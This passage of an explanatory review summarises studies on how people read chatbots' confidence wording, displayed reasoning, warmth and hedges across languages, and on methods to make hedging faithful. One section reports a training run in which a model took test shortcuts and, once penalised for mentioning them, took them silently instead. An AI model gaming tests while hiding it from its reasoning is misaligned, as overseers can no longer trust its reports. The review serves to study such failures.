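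Participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they said it had, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% accepted and 67% judged correctly when they said it hadn't. A feeling of understanding was therefore a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. That feeling may not have led people to accept answers, because they rated the explanation after judging the answer, and some may have called it helpful because they had already decided to believe the answer.

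### Five seconds of displayed thought

A display of "thinking" can affect readers even when it contains no reasoning about the problem. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people in the United States told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Before the chatbot gave advice, two groups saw a short "thought" for five seconds. The thoughts stressed expertise for one group, with phrases such as "evidence-based strategies", and emotional support for the other. A third group saw no thoughts.

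The table shows average ratings. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group that saw no thoughts.

| Rating | No thoughts | Expertise | Emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0 to 100) | 35.2 | 39.2 | 49.1* |
| Understanding and trust (0 to 100) | 61.7 | 71.6* | 65.4 |
| Overall empathy (0 to 100) | 45.8 | 52.2 | 55.6* |
| Warmth (1 to 7) | 4.01 | 4.22 | 4.71* |
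| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.19 | 5.58 | 5.29 |

Supportive thoughts made the chatbot seem warmer and more empathetic. Thoughts about expertise raised the score for understanding and trust by about 10 points, but only one of the four statements behind that score was about trust, and the other three were about whether the chatbot had understood the user. Cox and colleagues say the expertise version seemed more competent, which fits many participants' comments, but the competence ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

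The thoughts could also backfire. Some people called the supportive ones "patronizing", and others were disappointed when an impressive thought led to ordinary advice. The experiment did not measure whether anyone followed the advice, and it included no wrong advice for them to notice.

### Does displayed reasoning show where an answer came from?

In that experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote each thought in response to an instruction to stress expertise or support, and wrote the advice from the same prompt in all three groups. It did not look up any evidence-based strategies, yet one participant said of the expertise thoughts, "It affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources".

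People can make the same mistake with other kinds of supporting text. In the study by Palod and colleagues, a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had answered. People said 83% of the time that these arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the time for R1's own reasoning traces. In the study by Ding and colleagues, even the relevant citations came from a web search made after ChatGPT had answered, so they could support the answer but could not be its source.

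In the think-aloud study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 9 of the 16 participants treated ChatGPT's explanations as at least a partial account of how it reached its answers. Some thought so because it cited sources, and others because it worked step by step. Three participants, all with high technical knowledge, strongly disagreed.

A reasoning trace is more likely to describe how the model reached its answer, because the model writes it before the answer, and writing it tends to improve the answer. But the trace is still text that the model has learned to produce, and it may leave out something that affected the answer. Palod and colleagues cite research showing that the correctness of a trace is only loosely connected to the correctness of the answer. Users of the leading commercial chatbots usually see a summary instead of the trace, and the summary can leave out still more.

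Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. For example, a model might pass a programming test by copying the expected output instead of solving the problem. If developers penalise any reasoning that mentions this shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by solving the problem properly or by taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

Google reported a case like this in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Anyone judging the model by its written reasoning alone would have seen far fewer shortcuts and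 could easily have concluded that it had become more honest.

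## Do the same words work alike across languages, subjects and users?

People who read "I think it's Nouakchott" may rely on the answer in one conversation and look it up in another. The difference could come from the chatbot's other replies, the subject, the language or the reader. Researchers measure such differences by keeping the phrase the same and changing its setting.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *REL-A.I*, did this with the trivia game from their earlier work, again showing players only the opening of each reply. The openings included strengtheners, hedges and moderate markers such as "I believe it's". Each of the three experiments had 50 new players in the United States. Every player dealt with several systems, so the researchers could compare the same person's choices across them.

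### Greetings and perceived competence

In one experiment, two systems used the same markers, but one began half of its replies with a greeting. The table shows how much each greeting changed players' ratings and reliance.

| Greeting | Warmth | Competence | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm happy to help!" | +49.2% | +7.3% | +2.9% |
| "I'm glad you're interested in geography!" | +44.8% | +15.3% | +2.5% |
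| "I can assist you with that." | +12.7% | +4.8% | +1.7% |
| "Thank you for the question!" | +33.8% | +10.4% | +1.1% |
| "I'm here to help." | +25.5% | +2.8% | +0.1% (not significant) |
| Average | +33.2% | +8.1% | +1.68% |

Greetings made the system seem much warmer but barely changed how often players relied on its answers. If the last column is in percentage points, two players answering 30 questions each would together rely on about one more answer, on average.

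The paper's abstract gives a much larger figure, that people rely 30% more on models they see as more competent. This figure is a correlation and doesn't measure the effect of a greeting. The researchers grouped players by how much the greeting had changed their view of the system, and reliance differed by 30% between groups with different views of its competence. Players rated the system after the game, so some may have rated it as competent because they had already relied on it.

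Competence and reliance correlated at 0.96 across these groups, but averaging within groups hides much of the variation between people. In a separate analysis, perceived competence explained 33% of the variation in reliance, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.57.

### The system's other replies

In another experiment, both systems used 20 moderate markers. The confident system also used ten strengtheners, and the unconfident one used ten hedges. Players relied on moderate markers 52.4% of the time when they came from the confident system and 57.4% of the time when they came from the unconfident one. The paper's text gives 49% and 54%, also a gap of five percentage points. The difference was largest for "I'm pretty sure it's", at 20%.

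Players probably compared each phrase with the others the system used. "I'm pretty sure" was among the confident system's weakest phrases and the unconfident system's strongest. People do something similar when they learn how a friend ranks probability words. But the ranking doesn't measure accuracy. If answers with "I'm pretty sure" were right 55% of the time in both systems, players would still rely on the phrase more when it came from the unconfident one.

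This result also suggests that people don't always rely more on a system they consider more competent. Players relied more on the unconfident system's moderate markers, even though they rated that system as less competent (2.45 out of 5, compared with 3.35) and far fewer wanted to work with it again (39.8%, compared with 74%).

### The subject of the question

In the third experiment, five systems each answered questions on a different subject. The table shows how often players relied on each kind of marker.

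| Subject | Strengtheners | Moderate markers | Hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| College mathematics | 90.1% | 58.5% | 14.6% |
| Abstract algebra | 87.0% | 59.8% | 12.0% |
| Philosophy | 89.1% | 52.7% | 6.2% |
| World religions | 83.9% | 51.0% | 6.8% |
| Law | 83.3% | 49.6% | 7.3% |

Players relied on hedged answers about twice as often in the two mathematical subjects as in the others. The pattern was weaker for answers with strengtheners, which players relied on more often in philosophy than in algebra.

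Zhou and colleagues suggest that people expect machines to be good at calculation. Their pilot experiment only partly supports this. Players relied more on answers about accounting and clinical knowledge, which can involve calculations, than on answers about law and trivia. But with moderate markers, they relied on psychology answers almost as much as on clinical knowledge answers, and with strengtheners, they relied on psychology answers more than on those in any other subject.

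Players may also have thought the mathematics would be harder to look up. The Jain term "ajiva" is easy to look up with a search engine, but a search may not show whether a particular polynomial meets a criterion. Users' reactions to hedges in recorded chats also varied by task.

Relying more on mathematical answers is a mistake only if they are no more accurate than other answers. Language models have become much better at mathematics since 2024, so the extra reliance may now be justified.

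### Why a literal translation can change a marker's strength

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Ten people per language suggested phrases for certainty and doubt, and the researchers put the most common ones into example answers. They had GPT-4o and two Llama models answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each language and include such a phrase in each answer. Three people per language rated the certainty of GPT-4o's phrases from 1 to 7. The researchers classed phrases rated 1 or 2 as hedges, 3 to 5 as moderate markers and 6 or 7 as strengtheners.

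Raters classed the literal equivalents of "I think it is X" as moderate in French and German but as a hedge in Japanese. They classed "It is probably X" as moderate in French but as a hedge in German. With so few raters, some of these differences may reflect individual judgement. But linguists have found that Japanese speakers hedge routinely, partly to avoid sounding too assertive.

When a speaker hedges routinely, a hedge is weaker evidence of whether an answer is right. Suppose Ana and Ben each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Ana hedges 7 of her right answers and 15 of her wrong ones, so her hedged answers are right 32% of the time. Ben hedges 42 of his right answers and 24 of his wrong ones, so his hedged answers are right 64% of the time. A listener who knows them both should worry less when Ben hedges.

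GPT-4o broadly followed the usual patterns of each language. Hedges made up 59% of its markers in Japanese, while strengtheners made up 53% in German, 80% in Mandarin and 42% in English.

To measure reliance, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person played the trivia game half in English and half in the other language. The researchers left out Mandarin because the models had produced too few hedges in it.

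| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answers with strengtheners that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Strengtheners that people relied on | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Overreliance risk (the two rows above multiplied) | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

People relied more on Japanese markers, including both hedges and strengtheners, than on English ones. Reliance on hedges and moderate markers did not differ significantly between English and either French or German.

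The researchers conclude that Japanese carries the highest risk even though models hedge more in it, but their measure covers only answers with strengtheners and ignores how common those answers are. In German, 53 of every 100 GPT-4o answers with a marker had a strengthener, so about 5.1 of the 100 would be wrong, confidently worded and relied on. In Japanese, at most 41 had a strengthener, so at most 4.8 would be. A full comparison would also count the hedged mistakes that people relied on, which could make Japanese riskier than German after all.

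The error rates are also hard to compare because the researchers dropped replies without a usable marker. GPT-4o included such a marker in 89% of its French replies but only 29% of its English ones.

### Internal, verbalised and perceived confidence

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compare three kinds of confidence. Internal confidence is the probability the model gives an answer, verbalised confidence is the percentage or phrase it writes, and perceived confidence is how sure it sounds to a reader. For example, a model might give option B a probability of 60% and write "I'm quite sure it's B", which one reader takes to mean 75% and another 90%. Better training could bring the phrase closer to the 60%, but the two readers would still interpret the phrase differently.

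To study perceived confidence, the researchers had GPT-5 mini write answers with varying degrees of certainty in the same five languages plus Italian and Hindi. Seven to ten native speakers per language then rated 80 of these answers, giving a range for how likely the AI seemed to think each answer was to be right. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher ratings than most others to the least certain answers, and Japanese speakers gave lower ratings to the most certain ones. The answers were not translations of one another, so GPT-5 mini's choice of words may explain part of these differences.

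Speakers of the same language also disagreed. Japanese raters were split over a sentence meaning "I really don't have confidence, but I'll go with B for now". Some apparently took it to express almost no confidence, and others moderate doubt.

The Japanese ratings seem to conflict with the trivia game, in which people relied on Japanese strengtheners more than on English ones. The two studies used different phrases and participants, but both results could be true. Readers who expect a well-informed speaker to sound modest may need less certainty in the wording before they rely on an answer.

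Terranova and colleagues also tested 23 versions of open models. On multiple-choice questions, the models' probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by consistency, phrases and then percentages. Asking for a phrase seemed to worsen the calibration of the probabilities. Their average calibration error was 11 points with a simple prompt and 28 points when the prompt asked for a hedge and gave examples. When models answered without a list of options, phrases were slightly better calibrated than probabilities, but both had errors of about 50 points.

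Calibration was best in English, although its lead over French was not significant. Differences in accuracy explained only part of the calibration gap between English and the other languages. Someone using a chatbot in Hindi or Japanese may therefore get a less reliable signal of confidence, even if they understand the wording well.

Dialect can also matter within a language. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), speakers of African American English relied more on a chatbot that used Standard American English than on one that used their own dialect. Users of Queer slang did not show the same strong pattern with a chatbot that used their slang. The researchers suggest the difference may be because people often learn African American English at home as a first language but usually pick up Queer slang later.

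### Trust, familiarity and the choice to check

In many of these experiments, people could not check an answer before deciding. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let 199 people use any source and used a browser extension to record the pages they opened. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that was right on three. For half the participants, the chatbot wrote in a warm style, with emojis and openings such as "Amazing question!"

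The table shows how the odds of a participant choosing the right answer changed with each factor. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and a figure above 1 means they improved. The first four rows show the effect of a typical-sized increase (one standard deviation), and the last compares the warm chatbot with the neutral one. An asterisk marks a significant result.

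| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | 1.72* | 0.69* |
| Familiarity with the topic | 1.42* | 0.64* |
| Belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | 0.21* | 2.48* |
| Familiarity with AI terms ("chatbot literacy") | 0.86 | 1.51* |
| Warm style | 1.93 | 0.75 |

Trust made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. Over all six questions, the benefit of agreeing when it was right nearly cancelled out the harm of agreeing when it was wrong.

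More surprisingly, familiarity with a topic hurt when the chatbot was wrong, probably because the researchers had chosen common misconceptions as the wrong answers. One question was which non-primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, but a later study of Asian elephants became better known. Someone who vaguely remembered the elephant study would have found the chatbot's wrong answer convincing.

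The researchers treat trust as something people brought to the task, but they measured it afterwards. Catching the chatbot's mistakes may have lowered the trust people reported, which would make low trust look more protective than it was. The difficulty ratings have a similar problem, because participants gave them after answering each question. Someone who had just found the chatbot was wrong would naturally say the question was hard for it.

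Whether participants checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open websites. Whether an answer was correct had no detectable effect on whether they checked it.

Visiting more websites was not associated with greater accuracy either, perhaps because the researchers had picked questions on which online sources conflict. People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they used those tools more than usual. Their higher accuracy may therefore come more from other differences between people than from using the tools.

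### Does warmth have the same effect on everyone?

The warm style roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer, which would raise a 50% chance of agreement to about 67%. Yazan and colleagues argue that warmth sways people when the chatbot's answer conflicts with other sources. But the odds of agreeing with a right answer rose almost as much (1.93 times, compared with 2.05), and that increase only just missed statistical significance, so warmth may have made people agree more in general.

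The same researchers got a different result in a follow-up with 407 people in the United Kingdom. In Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), *Personalized to Persuade*, participants decided whether to approve a flood-protection budget that experts had recommended for a fictional city. An assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget changed their minds, and warmth had no detectable effect on their decisions. On a 100-point scale, warmth by itself made the assistant about 7 points less effective at lowering confidence in the experts.

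People who reported more familiarity with AI terms were also more likely to side with the assistant, whereas in the earlier experiment such people were better at avoiding its mistakes. The budget decision had no right answer, so siding with the assistant was not necessarily an error. Both studies relied on people's ratings of their own knowledge, which may partly measure confidence.

Culture may matter as well. In Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, 2,400 people in six countries chatted with a chatbot in their own languages about everyday topics such as food. Some versions of the chatbot had a human name, an informal tone or a warmer manner. People found the most humanlike version more human, but they did not entrust more points to it in a game that measured trust.

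Reported trust rose with humanlike design in Brazil and fell with one version in Japan. These results are tentative because each version had only about 100 people per country and the researchers compared many outcomes. The trust game measured willingness to hand over points rather than belief in a factual answer.

### Who and what researchers have rarely studied

None of the multilingual studies covers a language with little text available for training models. Researchers have compared users' reliance on individual markers in only four languages, and the participants also had advanced English. Someone who speaks only Japanese may read a chatbot's hedges differently.

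Most participants in all these studies were adults in online panels. In *The Decision to Verify*, most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install a browser extension, so those who stayed may have been unusually comfortable with technology. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call for research on children, older adults and lonely people.

The conversations were also short and mostly typed, with little at stake. *REL-A.I.* tested single replies, and the chats about food lasted about five minutes. These experiments are therefore weak evidence about people who talk to a voice assistant every day for a year, or who ask a chatbot about a frightening diagnosis.

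## Can replies be worded so that trust follows accuracy?

Developers can easily make a chatbot sound more or less sure of itself, but getting users to accept more of its right answers and fewer of its wrong ones is harder.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared a model's internal confidence in its answers with readers' estimates, based only on the replies, of the chance that those answers were right. The readers' estimates were less well calibrated than the model's confidence (the "calibration gap") and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (the "discrimination gap").

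In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions. The researchers picked questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, which meant that many answers were wrong.

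In the second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. They showed these versions to 179 new people regardless of the model's actual confidence, then kept only the ratings where the wording matched that confidence. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "not sure" when its confidence was 65% or lower and "sure" when it was above 75%.

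Each cell below gives the calibration error in percentage points, then the separation score for telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model confidence | 10.4 / 0.75 | 15.4 / 0.75 | 14.1 / 0.78 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 26.4 / 0.59 | 29.1 / 0.60 | 16.5 / 0.59 |
| Readers, wording matched to model confidence | 15.0 / 0.69 | 22.5 / 0.65 | 11.1 / 0.69 |

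Readers given ordinary explanations could tell right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. Matching the wording to the model's confidence closed between a third and two-thirds of the gap between how well readers' judgments and the model's own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the separation score for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 instead of 0.69, which is still better than with ordinary explanations. The researchers also only simulated the matching. Nobody used a chatbot whose wording consistently followed its confidence, so the study can't show whether people would learn to rely on such wording.

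Matched wording improved participants' judgement but not the accuracy of their own answers in the multiple-choice part, where they chose an answer after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Kim's participants did get more answers right after seeing first-person hedges, but they could search the internet.

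Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The separation score was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for replies that gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure", which is probably not a real difference. Leaving out explanations that give readers nothing to check may therefore reduce unearned trust.

Asking a model to sound doubtful can also make its answer worse. When asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered velocity. The researchers then asked for a very short explanation of why it was not sure, which implied that there was a reason for doubt. GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might have different velocities and switched to a wrong answer, linear momentum.

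### Prompting and training models to hedge faithfully

Ideally, a model would choose a suitable hedge by itself. Two methods aim to improve faithfulness. Researchers score both on Yona's scale, where never hedging gets about 0.5 and a perfect match gets 1.

*MetaFaith* does this with a prompt based on metacognition, the psychological term for awareness and control of one's own thinking. The researchers wrote a master prompt, which GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet used to write instructions for another model's system prompt. The most successful instructions described that model as very good at judging what it knows and gave examples of hedges.

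The table shows faithfulness scores on questions about people and things, many of them obscure. Ranges show how the scores differed between instructions written by GPT-4o and by Claude.

| Model | Simple request to express uncertainty | Examples of hedges only | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
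| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The metacognitive description helped every model, but instructions without it produced between half and three-quarters of the gain. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from showing the model what suitable hedges look like, although the researchers conclude that the description is crucial.

This method is easy to apply because it needs no training or access to a model's inner workings, and it largely preserved accuracy. Human judges preferred its replies to those from the simple request 83% of the time. But the judges didn't use the replies to make decisions, so their preference doesn't show that users would catch more mistakes.

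Methods for matching confidence to accuracy can make wording less faithful. One such method has a model list relevant facts and reflect on them before stating its confidence. It lowered GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score from 0.57 to 0.21 on the same questions.

Eikema and colleagues changed the models themselves. They created training examples in five steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A program divides the answer into separate claims. The researchers skipped this step in their experiments because nearly all the answers made only one claim.
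3. A second program estimates the model's confidence in each claim from how consistent its repeated answers are.
4. A conversion table supplies the matching hedge, such as "very likely" for 80–90%.
5. Another model works the hedge into the sentence.

The researchers did this for ten answers to each of 5,654 questions, then trained the original model on the hedged versions. Creating these examples and a second set with the hedge at the end took 15 hours. Training each model took about two and a half hours on one high-end chip. A trained model can hedge without first answering each question many times.

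The faithfulness score of OLMo2 13B, an open model, rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on questions similar to its training examples. Asking it to express uncertainty had raised the score only to 0.58. The model did nearly as well on two other sets of questions. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

These scores don't reflect a practical problem with the trained model, which often casts doubt on its own answers. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley had. For more than half of the test questions, it named an answer and called it "impossible" or "almost impossible". The conversion table assigns those words to answers that the model rarely repeats. But a rarely repeated answer may still be correct, and a person in that position would say "I don't know".

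The accuracy test did not detect this problem because it counted any reply containing the right answer as correct. For a film that Woody Allen directed, "It is impossible that Woody Allen directed it" would count as correct. More natural hedges might work just as well, since a different set that included "uncertain" and "maybe" scored 0.80.

Neither method prevents confident mistakes, such as the journey time learned from an old timetable.

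### Is a hedged answer better than no answer?

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the most developed argument for faithful hedging. They think language models have become more accurate mainly by learning more facts, not by getting better at recognising what they don't know. Models may never be able to separate all their right answers from their wrong ones. They call this shortfall in the model's own confidence a discrimination gap, a term Steyvers and colleagues use for a difference between readers and the model.

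Because of this gap, a model that reduces errors by refusing to answer must also withhold many right answers. The researchers simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 75 of 100 questions right and has a separation score of 0.71. To reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers, or 39 of the 75. With a score of 0.85, at the top of the range they found in earlier studies, it would still have to withhold about 28%. The loss becomes small only at a score of about 0.95.

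One proposal is for models to hedge uncertain answers instead of withholding them. Suppose a model has 100 answers that are each 60% likely to be right. Withholding them all avoids about 40 mistakes but also loses about 60 right answers, which hedging would keep. Faithful hedging also seems more achievable than perfect accuracy, because the hedge only has to match the model's own confidence.

Their proposed definition counts only confident errors as hallucinations, so a suitably hedged mistake would not be one. This could make a chatbot's record look better without making its users safer. A hedged mistake does less harm only if the reader responds to the hedge. If readers ignore the hedges, they accept all 40 mistakes, and if they reject every hedged answer, they lose the 60 right answers, just as they would if the model had refused to answer.

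Kim's experiment suggests a result in between. A user who accepted answers at the same rates as people who never saw hedges would accept about 53 of the 60 right answers and 27 of the 40 wrong ones. A user who accepted them at the rates the first-person group showed for hedged answers would accept about 54 right and 19 wrong. Hedging would prevent about eight mistakes without reducing the number of right answers accepted, though perhaps only for people who can look up the answer.

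Yona and colleagues consider the objection that users prefer decisive answers. They reply that their proposal does not cover creative tasks, and that a chatbot can flag one doubtful date or line of code without hedging everything. Their reply addresses the complaint that hedges are annoying but not the worry that people will misread them, though they accept that users must be able to interpret expressions of uncertainty.

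They also propose that "I am confident" should mean the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. Ordinary users don't seem to read it this way. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), eight AI users explained what they thought a chatbot's confidence meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or based on its source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already "double-checked", so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

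Mistaking consistency for accuracy does little harm if a model's internal confidence is well calibrated, but it matters when the model is consistently wrong.

Hedges that give the reason for doubt might be easier to act on. Yona and colleagues contrast "It depends on what you meant by X" with "I do not recall X". A user can respond to the first by clarifying the question and to the second by looking up the answer. A chatbot that can search the web could also use its own uncertainty to decide when to look something up, which would leave the user less to check.

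Training models to word replies this way is difficult. A training example that says "I don't know" becomes misleading once a newer model has learned the fact. A model could also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions an obscure name, without using its internal confidence.

### Showing uncertainty by word, step or answer

A single hedge can't show which part of a long reply is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested more detailed displays of uncertainty with 192 people in the United States. Each person answered eight hard medical questions. GPT-4o mini had written the replies they saw, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web.

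One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. A third saw a diagram with percentages for the main claim and each argument for or against it. The fourth saw individual words shaded darker red the less certain the model had been of them.

| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' own accuracy |
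|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays clearly helped. Shading individual words raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers by about six points, and the overall increase in agreement was significant. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

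People who saw the diagram checked answers less. They clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with no uncertainty information, and searched the web less. Yet they accepted wrong answers almost as often. Either the diagram helped as much as the checking it replaced, or the checking had not caught many mistakes. One participant reported checking answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right.

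The experiment can't show which format is best, because the numbers behind the displays also differed. The model generated its own percentages for whole answers and arguments, while the shading used the probabilities of individual words. A word's probability can be low just because the model could have phrased the fact in several ways. The researchers also deliberately left the figures uncorrected, as a typical chatbot might, and some participants noticed that they didn't match the quality of the answers. More accurate figures might have led participants to better decisions.

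### Confidence labels and links to evidence

Simpler labels had small effects in a much larger experiment by Warren and colleagues. Each of 5,151 US adults saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or a medicine dose. Some screenshots had no indicator. Others had a label, a speech bubble or a percentage showing high or low confidence, icons for sources, or icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree". The confidence shown did not depend on whether the answer was right.

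People rated answers shown with high confidence as slightly more accurate than those shown with low confidence (3.77 versus 3.62 out of 5). They rated right answers 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. The confidence indicator was uninformative, but it affected people's ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did.

The researchers then revealed whether each answer was right. After that, the type of indicator made no significant difference to trust. Among people who had seen a high or low confidence level, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell further after high confidence (0.57 points) than after low confidence (0.41).

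Warren and colleagues suggest erring on the side of low confidence, partly because trust fell more after a confident wrong answer than after a hedged right one. But that comparison mixes the effect of the wording with the effect of being wrong. Too much caution would also lead people to reject right answers. The participants rated a chatbot without acting on its advice, so the experiment can't show how serious that problem would be.

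People may also say they want to know how confident a chatbot is but not ask it. In the same researchers' survey of 1,000 US users, 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident about medical advice. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways respondents checked answers.

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, tried to make chatbot answers easier to check by linking claims to evidence. Their system divides an answer and the scientific papers behind it into individual claims, then marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out.

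Twenty-six researchers used PaperTrail for one task and a version with ordinary citations for another. In each task, they asked a chatbot about scientific papers and then edited text it had written. They trusted the chatbot significantly less when they used PaperTrail but did not change significantly more of its text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to the effort and time editing takes. Participants also found the screen cluttered.

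The study measured reliance by how many characters people added, deleted or replaced, relative to the length of the text. This measure doesn't show whether the changes corrected mistakes. Someone who carefully checked a paragraph and found it accurate would leave it unchanged, and so would someone who never read it. The study shows that lower trust doesn't necessarily lead to more editing, but it doesn't show that people accepted just as many errors.

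### Should chatbots sound less human, or more?

Designers disagree about how to handle wording that imitates people. One option is to remove claims such as "I understand", which a chatbot can produce without having understood the request. But such claims can help people feel heard.

The opposite option is to imitate human expressions of doubt more fully, which Dennis Ulmer and colleagues call "anthropomimetic uncertainty". People already have practice interpreting one another's hedges, so if a chatbot hedged in the same way, users would need less explanation of what it meant.

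A chatbot could adapt its wording to each user, as friends do when they learn what each other's "probably" means. Eikema and colleagues, who cite Ulmer's work in connection with this idea, also trained a version of their model to estimate its confidence as a number. A program could then turn that number into a phrase that each user would understand correctly. If the model were 60% confident in an answer, someone who takes "likely" to mean 95% would see a word other than "likely".

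A chatbot can add "um" to any sentence, whether or not it is unsure, so copying how people sound doesn't make its doubt as informative as theirs. In *MetaFaith*, asking models to express uncertainty like a human improved faithfulness about as much as asking them directly. Encouraging filler words raised the scores of five models by another 0.02 to 0.08. Giving the models personality traits raised one score, left two unchanged and lowered two. These scores measure whether the wording matches a model's confidence, not how readers respond to it.

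Experiments with readers don't settle the question either. In Kim's study, "I'm not sure" lowered agreement across the whole group, but "it's not clear" had the larger effect on the answers that contained it. A chatbot may be able to convey uncertainty without sounding like a person.

The two proposals are partly compatible, because a developer can remove claims of understanding and keep hedges that match the model's confidence. The Porto reply could begin "You want to reach Porto before lunch", without "I understand that", and the traveller could still correct a misunderstanding. The reply could also keep "I'm not sure" before the claim about changing the ticket, provided the model is less certain of that claim.
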